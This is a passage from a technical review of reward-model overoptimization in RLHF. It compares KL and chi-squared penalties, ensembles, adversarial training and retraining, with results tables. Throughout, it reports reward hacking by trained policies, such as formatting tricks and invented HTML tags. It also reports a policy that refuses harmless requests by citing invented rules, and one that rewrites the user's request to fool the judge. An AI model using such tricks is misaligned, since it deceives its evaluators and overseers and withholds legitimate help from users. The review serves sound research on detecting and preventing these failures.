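| 0.1 | 357 | 0.061 |
| 0.002 | 1,122 | 0.887 |

At these ratings, the gold judge should prefer the second policy's stories about 99% of the time. The five settings did not rank in perfect order, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The KL values are approximate because the experimenters smoothed them.

Even with the weakest penalty, the policy was less than one nat from its starting point when its rating peaked, and the runs lasted only about 260 steps. The stronger penalties probably stopped the policies while they were still improving. The sweep therefore shows the harm of too much regularization, but not whether a penalty would help in a longer run where quality eventually falls. The results also depend on a gold judge that may share errors with the training judge.

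Ackermann and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school mathematics, with either an answer checker or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge supplying the reward for correctness. The judge saw the reference answer and gave each solution a score from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
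|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5B policy | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B policy | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Answer checker, 0.5B policy | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer checker, 1.5B policy | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

When the judge provided the reward and there was no penalty, the larger policy ended up giving almost no correct answers, while the smaller one still improved. Policies added excess brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge. The penalty prevented the collapse, but it reduced the smaller policy's accuracy when an answer checker provided the reward, so it is most useful when the reward is easy to exploit. Each result for the larger policy comes from a single run, so the difference between the two sizes may not be reliable.

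Early stopping might account for much of the penalty's benefit under the judge, because accuracy in the unpenalized run with the smaller policy peaked early and then fell. But in a second experiment, on general instructions, every method used early stopping, and a 3-billion-parameter policy won 52.8% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with a penalty and 44.2% when trained without one. Tuning the penalty's weight gave the penalized policy more chances to do well, but the result suggests that a penalty sometimes does more than end training sooner.

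### Changing the path

Developers can also reset the penalty periodically so that it measures distance from the current policy instead of the original one. In theory, this is equivalent to using a weaker penalty. The best policy after one round is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/λ), and a second round gives π₀ × exp(2r/λ). After i rounds, the result is the same as one round with a penalty of weight λ/i.

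In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, however, resets gave a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy a higher gold score than any fixed weight did. With resets, its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time according to the gold reward model, compared with 62.2% under an ordinary penalty. For the largest Qwen policy tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, resets made almost no difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

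The Pythia result is evidence that more than the final KL matters. Ackermann and colleagues explain it by how sharply the proxy reward changes when the policy changes slightly. An exploit often depends on exact details, such as a particular format, so a small change to the policy can sharply lower its proxy score. Good answers tend to keep their scores under small changes. Training for longer between resets moves the policy toward regions where the reward is flatter, and they found that the proxy is more accurate there.

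Gradient regularization, the last column in the table above, does this directly. It penalizes the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the expected reward changes with the policy's weights. It places no limit on distance from the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail when a blind spot is broad, so that many variations of the same bad answer score well. A judge that gives high scores to any long, confident answer might have such a blind spot.

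A KL penalty can even preserve hacking that training would otherwise reduce. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made accepted wrong answers rarer. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the policy back toward the starting model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL

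If a reward model makes extremely large errors often enough, a KL limit gives no protection. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the starting policy's proxy scores have a heavy tail, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

Their construction takes the answers that score above some threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. These answers contribute at least t × c/t, or c, to the average score, however high the threshold. The KL is approximately:

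(c/t) × log[(c/t) / (starting probability of scoring above t)]

As t grows, the modified policy uses the high-scoring answers less often, which lowers the KL, but those answers are also rarer under the original policy, which raises it. With a heavy tail, the first effect is larger because the logarithm in the KL grows more slowly than t.

The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is exp(−t). In every case c is 10 and the average proxy score rises by 10 or more:

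| Threshold t | Share of answers above it after the change | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy-tailed errors, the policy gives the same answers as before 99.999% of the time, so its true quality hardly changes while its proxy score rises sharply. If the errors are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the rise in proxy score. If they are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty improves true quality without limit.

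The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Current reward models also don't seem to have errors of this kind. Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for strings that Starling 7B, an open reward model, would score highly. The best string scored about 1.9 points above the starting policy's average, but the starting policy was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out better ones.

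A bounded reward, such as a judge's share of favorable votes, can't have a heavy tail. Policies still hack such judges, and Gao and colleagues saw quality fall with reward models that may also have had light tails. The errors in those cases probably depend on what the answer is like, so the reassuring result for light tails doesn't apply. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards works as well as it does.

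*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence rules out unlimited proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

### A heavier penalty on rare answers

KL is lenient toward answers that the starting policy almost never wrote, and these are often the ones a reward model misjudges. The chi-squared divergence is much stricter:

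χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) − 1

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before, while χ² averages the ratio itself. Suppose training raises a common answer from 10% to 20% and a rare one from one in a million to 1%. The common answer contributes 0.14 to the KL and 0.4 to the χ² divergence. The rare one contributes only 0.09 to the KL but 100 to the χ² divergence.

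Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved that limiting χ² gives a guarantee about true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ on the starting policy's answers. If each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy, then:

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)] / ρ

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.8 and a χ² divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 0.75. If further training raises the proxy gain to 2.2 and the χ² divergence to 16, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the policy might now be worse than the starting policy. To use the formula, the developer has to estimate the correlation only on ordinary answers from the starting policy, which are the easiest for people to check.

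The researchers tested penalties on a chat model, using a larger reward model as the true reward, and on the simulated environments described earlier. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty weight. In glucose monitoring, an agent adjusts a simulated patient's insulin, and scores are in thousands:

| Training | Chat model | Glucose monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
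| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | Same as on actions | −47.6 |

Either penalty prevented the chat model's collapse. The χ² penalty's lead over KL was 0.13 points, smaller than the standard deviation of the KL results between runs (0.27). The χ² results varied less. This is weak evidence that χ² leads to better answers, though the χ² penalty may be easier to use. The experimenters also chose the best penalty weight using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

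In glucose monitoring, what was penalized mattered far more. A slightly lower insulin dose at each step barely changes the distribution of actions, but over time it can move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the situations the agent reaches prevents this. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chat model that writes a single answer, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

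Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also argue that the KL penalty is too weak. They change one line of direct preference optimization to add a χ² term, and prove that the resulting method limits overoptimization when training uses a fixed set of comparisons.

### The KL budget that preference data can support

With these penalties, the developer still has to decide how far the policy should move. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving the policy further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization.

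Their model treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The upper bound is:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL half of the bound starts from a policy that knows nothing about the scores, so the gold score of its chosen answer is a normal draw. A standard inequality relates any other policy's average to its KL from this one. For every positive number t:

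gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why gold scores initially rise with the square root of KL, as in the laws that Gao and colleagues fitted.

The data half of the bound comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contains no information about any other answer, so choosing one has an expected gain of zero. At best, the policy can choose the highest-scoring of about 2pM normal draws. The expected maximum of N such draws is at most σ√(2 log N), which gives the bound after a small correction for prompts with no relevant labeled answers. Noisy labels can't raise this limit. Aouad and colleagues constructed datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound.

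They tested how the gain grows with data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They also reweighted the same answers by exp(r/λ), which approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

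For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels were noisy, log M fitted slightly better than √log M. The experiment therefore clearly shows diminishing returns but doesn't firmly establish the square root. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, so part of the benefit could come from more varied prompts. They didn't train any policies or use human labels.

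If performance follows √log M, more data raises the limit slowly. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million raises √log M from 3.55 to 4.15, so a hundredfold increase in labeling raises the achievable gain by about 17%.

The achievable gain could increase somewhat more if few of the labeled answers are relevant to a typical prompt. This may have been true in the experiment. Best-of-n with 8,192 answers reaches only 8 nats, well below 12.6. Under the formula, even the largest datasets could therefore limit performance only if p was about 0.5% or less. At 0.5%, the same hundredfold increase in data would raise the achievable gain by about 25%. In either case, it adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL budget that the data can support.

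The bound levels off when K exceeds the data term, but in real experiments the gold score can fall. The formula can therefore suggest when further optimization stops helping, but not how much it lowers the gold score.

### A fixed budget and a stronger policy

In this theory, the useful KL budget depends on the information in the preference data, not on the policy's capability. A developer who switches to a stronger policy but keeps the same reward model therefore has no reason to allow more KL. The policy could still affect the size of the gain through σ, the spread in quality among its answers. If a stronger policy's answers are more uniformly good, the same budget improves them less, which would fit the smaller improvements Gao and colleagues saw in their larger policy.

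The same KL budget might also be less safe for a stronger policy, because a blind spot in the reward model can lie close to the starting policy in KL. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that an undesirable behavior can require very little KL. They considered an idealized starting policy that imitates people by weighing every program that fits their past behavior. One of these programs imitates people until something unprecedented happens, and then maximizes the reward.

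Past behavior can't rule this program out. If it takes 20 more bits to write than plain imitation, the imitator gives it about a millionth as much weight. A policy can then switch to it with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More data on how people behave hardly raises this figure, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

They also trained a policy based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher talking to a student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and the policy had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a safe, neutral score each time. The policy used much of its budget to switch to silence and needed little more to stay silent.

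When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the trained policy to the original model only 15.3% of the time with the 10-nat budget and 11.3% with the 20-nat budget. Even the 20-nat budget averages less than 0.1 nats per token, so a KL limit that looks tight per token can allow a complete change in behavior.

Cohen and colleagues trained only one size of model, so their experiment doesn't show whether a more capable policy needs less KL to reach a blind spot. The way KL is calculated suggests that it might. Suppose a weak policy makes a subtle error in one answer in a million and a stronger one makes it in 3% of its answers. For the error to appear in half of all answers, the weak policy has to move about 6.2 nats and the stronger one only 1.1. With a budget of 3 nats, the error could appear in at most about 26% of the weak policy's answers and 93% of the stronger one's.

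The few direct measurements don't show this effect. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at nearly the same KL, and in Wang's experiments the smaller policy exploited its judge's errors at a lower KL than the larger one did. But none of those policies was very capable, and even a small policy could exploit their judges' errors. The inference is about errors that only a capable policy is likely to trigger, and no experiment has yet measured how much KL a policy needs to exploit those.

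## Do ensembles and fresh preference labels close the gap?

Ensembles and fresh preference labels can remove some of the reward model's errors, whereas a KL penalty leaves them in place. In experiments, ensembles and fresh labels each reduce overoptimization without eliminating it, and neither corrects a mistake that the labelers make consistently.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. The preference data push the members toward similar scores on familiar kinds of answer but constrain them much less on unfamiliar ones, where chance differences in training can lead to different scores. Disagreement should therefore indicate that some members have scored an answer wrongly, and developers can give that answer a lower reward.

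Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning k scores into one reward:

- Mean: (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k
- Minimum: the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ
- Variance penalty: mean − λ × variance

The three rules can pick three different answers. Suppose an ensemble has three members and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
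|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 0 | **2.00** | 0 | −0.33 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 |
| C | 2, 2, 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | **1.25** |

Taking the mean selects A because one member scored it very high, possibly in error. Taking the minimum selects B, the only answer that no member scores below 1. Penalizing variance selects C because its average is enough above B's to outweigh the penalty for a little disagreement.

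*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats an answer's reward R as a distribution instead of a single number, and derives cautious rewards by guarding against unfavorable values. The standard formula is −τ × log(average of exp(−R/τ)), where a smaller τ means more caution. It approaches the mean when τ is very large and the minimum when τ is close to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals mean − variance/(2τ), which is the third rule.

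### Five reward models from one starting point

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in an open-source version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same comparisons, on 46,000 prompts, and differed only in data order and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score. In some runs, the experimenters mislabeled a random 25% of the comparisons to approximate how often people disagree with one another.

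With the 44-million-parameter proxies, using an ensemble to choose the best of 12,500 answers gave a gold score up to about 30% higher than using a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Taking the minimum score across the ensemble or penalizing variance led to no overoptimization, but taking the mean led to some when the labels were noisy.

PPO was a harder test because, without a KL penalty, the policy overoptimized even under the two cautious ensemble rules, though less than it did against a single reward model. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped this without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 20 times as large (0.2) to stop overoptimization, and the policy then improved much less.

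As the theory predicts, the policy drifts toward answers that the ensemble members disagree about unless the reward discourages it. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5 times when PPO maximized their mean, but only by about 20% when it maximized the penalized score.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't predict whether it was safe to optimize. The model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. A developer couldn't have identified the robust model in advance, which is another reason to use all five as an ensemble.

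*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* also gives win rates for proxies of different sizes, all with noisy labels. A win rate here is how often the gold model scored an answer obtained with the variance penalty above one obtained with a single reward model:

| Proxy size | Policy's size relative to proxy | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 200 times | 61.3% | 59.0% |
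| 44 million | 32 times | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 times | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The ensemble was no more useful when the policy was much larger than its reward models. If anything, it helped most when they were about the same size. But every run used the same policy model, so the table shows the effect of larger reward models, not stronger policies. The runs with the largest reward models also had twice as many PPO steps.

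An ensemble can use little more compute than a single model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output layers reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. The policy and the proxy reward model both had 1.3 billion parameters.

### Different pretraining, same bad habits

All of Coste and colleagues' ensemble members started from the same pretrained model, so they may have inherited the same errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this matters. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times on preference data. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

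On ordinary test data, the largest reward models predicted people's preferences between summaries with similar accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

More varied members made a better ensemble. When the 3-billion-parameter reward models chose among summaries, the winners beat the starting policy's summaries at these rates, according to a larger reward model:

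| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five members, different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining | 90% |

During reinforcement learning, the larger model's score often fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members had different pretraining, where it happened only at the smallest size. Those scores may be too high, because the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, showed more reward hacking.

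Some reward hacks scored well with every member of the ensemble. In the preference data, about 8% of chatbot answers were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training against an ensemble whose members were pretrained differently, the policy wrote about half of its answers as lists. Summaries grew to twice their original length and copied much longer stretches of the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, which makes factual mistakes less likely but also makes summaries less useful.

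Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members of an ensemble extend the same pattern beyond the training data, as in the earlier example of a proxy that rewards length. The members then agree on unfamiliar answers, where the method needs them to disagree.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results are less favorable to ensembles than Coste and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Eisenstein and colleagues used preference data from people rather than from a gold model. They also looked for specific bad behaviors, which an average score can hide.

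### When every member learns from the same labeler

The benefit of averaging depends on how similar the members' errors are. If J members make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then:

variance of the mean's error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the errors of J reward models have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the ensemble is equivalent to J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.56, or about 1.8, independent models.

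Afrin and Shihab also proved that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member gives an answer a score of 3, the answer may be worth 3, or it may be worth 0 and overrated by 3. No calculation from the scores can distinguish these cases, because the scores are identical. In the earlier three-member example, if a fourth answer supports a false claim with an invented statistic and all three members score it at 3, all three rules pick it.

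Weak supervision produces this kind of error because, when every member learns from one labeler, they all learn that labeler's consistent mistakes. In the earlier example of a 40-point gap between acceptance and accuracy, a perfect ensemble would reproduce the labelers' verdicts and narrow the gap only to 30 points. Coste and colleagues' noisy labels don't test this case, because the mistakes in those labels were random.

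A direct test would involve training an ensemble on labels from a weak model with known blind spots, optimizing policies against the ensemble, and checking the policies' answers against the truth. None of these studies did this, but a few come close.

Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with an exact check of the final answer as the gold reward. Averaging all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single model (interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Five other rules, including the minimum, a penalty for disagreement and weights based on the members' correlations, did not measurably beat averaging. The answers came from a model with only 360 million parameters, which solved about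 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test provides little evidence about errors that take skill to write.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case of agreement. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy earned reward when its answer to a mathematics problem matched the most common answer among its own samples. The reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end the policy answered "1" to almost every problem, so nearly all its samples agreed on an answer that was almost always wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) proposes pooling the votes of several policies, which should help with errors specific to one policy but not with those they share.

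Shared errors may matter less when judges only filter the training data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared preference data filtered by majority vote with data from a filter that allows for correlated errors. The share of bad labels in the two datasets differed by 4.4 percentage points, but this made no measurable difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The paper leaves open whether the difference would matter for much larger policies.

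### Looking for errors before the policy does

A developer can also search for a reward model's errors and train it not to make them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to produce answers that the target reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores very low. They added about 1,000 of these to the preference data as the rejected answers in new comparisons, then retrained the target. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

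Policies trained against the resulting reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best scores were only slightly higher, so the main benefit was more reliable training. The whole procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

The attacks also show that a policy needs little capability to exploit a large reward model. An attacker with 8 billion parameters found bad answers that reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters scored above ordinary ones. People judged the attacker's answers worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that simply repeated the prompt, and the 340-billion-parameter model gave them to answers without punctuation. Although the second reward model steered the attacker toward bad answers, the attacker was less than a fortieth of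 the size of the largest model it exploited. This suggests that a large reward model isn't safe merely because the policy is smaller.

Bukharin and colleagues give a reason not to penalize every disagreement between reward models. The correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on answers from the starting policy and −0.70 on the attacker's answers. Disagreement is therefore a good sign of an extreme error but almost useless for telling which of two ordinary answers is better. A penalty may just add noise early in training, when most answers are ordinary.

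The search relies on disagreement between the two reward models, so it can't find an answer that both overrate. Shared errors may also have affected the evaluation. Llama 405B, acting as a judge, agreed that the attacker's answers were worse in 99% of cases for the 27-billion-parameter model and 82% for the largest. It agreed in only 24% for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is also a Llama model and may share some of the judge's errors.

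Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid this dependence by using rules, such as that inserting an unrelated sentence into an answer should never raise its score. They trained reward models to obey several such rules and report less reward hacking in the policies trained against those models. Rules like these can correct errors that every labeler and reward model would miss, but only if someone can describe the errors in advance, and nobody has a comparable rule for subtle mistakes in a proof.

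### New labels for the current policy

As a policy changes, its answers become less like those in the original preference data. Developers can have labelers compare the policy's current answers, then train a new reward model on those comparisons. They may repeat this for several rounds.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law, R = d(α − β log d) with d = √KL, to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)). The total is:

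R = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the gain from retraining. With the invented values used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round reaches its peak score of 1.36 at d = 2.72. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give a score of 3.24. Retraining doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't recover what the policy loses to random noise in the scores.

Assuming that α and β stay the same across rounds is very optimistic, because a policy should have less to gain in each round as it gets better. Under that assumption, if each round continued to its own peak, four rounds would improve the policy four times as much as one, and more rounds would improve it without limit. Gao and colleagues also expect the law to fail when the rounds become too short.

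Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled comparisons for 1,000 prompts. Overoptimization became milder from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. But a reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons still did much better in round four than in round one, so comparing the current policy's answers helps even when each round uses the same number of prompts. In round one, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, the score in round four stayed positive at that distance, however the researchers combined the data.

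Combining the reward models from different rounds helped less than pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores from all rounds worked no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking either the average or the minimum score worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

Better reward models did not repair a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in round two, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Its answers had become so uniform that training had little variety to work with. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies steadily improved results on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest, although it discards whatever the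 policy had learned in earlier rounds.

An ensemble's disagreement may not show which answers most need new labels. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study in which choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random.

### Stronger policies, same labelers

None of these studies compared policies of different strengths against the same ensemble or the same retraining schedule. Wolf and colleagues used a policy with only 410 million parameters, and they justify that size partly by citing Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes.

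In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used a policy with 14 billion parameters and an ensemble of three reward models with 1.7 billion each, but they varied the policy's earlier training, not its size. Their results are also hard to interpret because their measure of the proxy–gold gap divides each reward by its initial value, and in one condition it reaches about minus three million.

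Fresh labels could help less when the policy is more capable. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the labeler was right by definition, no matter how much the policy changed. But human labelers may accept more of a policy's wrong answers as it learns to make them convincing, unless something like a critic in a debate points out the flaws. Collecting more comparisons from the same labelers, or training more reward models on those comparisons, would not correct these labeling errors.

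## Do larger or more accurate reward models close the gap?

Larger reward models usually allow higher peak quality and delay overoptimization, but size alone has not reliably prevented it. Accuracy on a fixed test set is an even weaker guide, because policy training can produce answers that the test set doesn't contain.

### Judges of four sizes

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested judges of several sizes against the same three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B). Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters that reasons before it answers. It scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They then trained the policies against these smaller judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, while the gold judge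 scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The first judges gave scores without written reasoning. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later. But by the end every policy was severely hacking its judge, even a 4-billion-parameter (4B) policy trained against a 14B judge. A KL penalty didn't prevent this in runs with the Llama policy and the 14B judge.

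The delay is consistent with earlier results. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, β fell as the proxy grew. Raychev and colleagues' larger answer-only judges produced better policies, and in each of Wang's model families the policy fooled the larger judge less. These studies measured the benefit of a larger reward model at the peak or after limited optimization. Liu and colleagues continued training well past the peak, and by then the benefit had disappeared.

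A larger judge therefore gives a developer more useful training before quality falls, but its score still doesn't show when to stop.

### A gold judge that failed

At first, judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem. These judges, which had 4 or 8 billion parameters, were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then trained with GRPO to match its scores more closely. Policies trained against them ended with high gold scores and showed no late collapse. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

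Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 examples from the Llama policy trained against the 4B judge. The policy had consistently earned its scores by citing invented rules to refuse harmless requests, the trick mentioned earlier. The judge's instructions already warned about answers written to game the score, and more specific warnings didn't help the gold judge detect the trick.

The same policy also deceived GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training. GPT-4.1 judged the answers for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on a set of harder, mostly technical prompts. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark.

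In a smaller experiment, a Llama policy trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy learned to expand the user's request with requirements that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these additions as real and mark down the other answer. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both.

Like Bukharin and colleagues' attacker, the first Llama policy fooled a judge far larger than itself, even though it had trained against a judge half its own size. The parameter counts somewhat overstate how much larger the gold judge was, since gpt-oss-120b uses only some of its parameters for each token. The policy had the advantage of about a thousand training steps in which to find an answer that scored well. The judges' weights stayed fixed, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

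The gold judge also failed as a measure of quality. The proxy and gold scores were both high at the end, so by scores alone the reasoning judges had nearly closed the gap. The failure became clear only when people read the answers. Other experiments that use a gold model could contain the same kind of error, even if their proxy–gold gap is small. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are now well behind the strongest models, and these results don't show whether a current model would detect the tricks.

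### What the reasoning judges copied

To find out why the reasoning judges led to such high gold scores, Liu and colleagues changed how they trained the judges. In one variant, the judges trained with GRPO alone and never saw the gold judge's reasoning. In another, the judges imitated shorter reasoning. In a third, an answer-only judge received a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt.

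The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. A value of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High at the end |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High at the end |
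| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Lower on average |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned with GRPO alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, answer-only with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |

Policies hacked the judge that agreed most often with the gold judge in the usual way. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than either 14B judge did, yet policies trained against it ended with much higher gold scores. Agreement on the fixed test set therefore did not predict the results of training.

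The amount of reasoning also mattered. The three 8B judges that imitated the gold judge wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens of reasoning on average, and policies trained with the 980-token judge got the highest gold scores. At 1.7B, gold scores still declined late in training when the judge imitated the gold judge's reasoning, but less than with an answer-only judge of that size. The original Qwen3 4B model, which was not trained on the gold judge's scores, gave policies only limited improvement.

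Liu and colleagues suggest that learning the gold judge's reasoning provides more detailed supervision than learning its scores. A less favorable explanation is that a judge that imitates this reasoning also copies the gold judge's blind spots. A policy that exploits those blind spots in the training judge would then raise its gold score too.

Raychev and colleagues' results fit this second explanation, since their answer-only gold judge usually gave higher scores to policies trained against answer-only judges. In both experiments, policies scored best when the training judge worked the same way as the gold judge. The two experiments also used different tasks and training methods, so this is only suggestive. Copied blind spots can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4.1 accepted the same answers.

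### More accurate, and easier to hack

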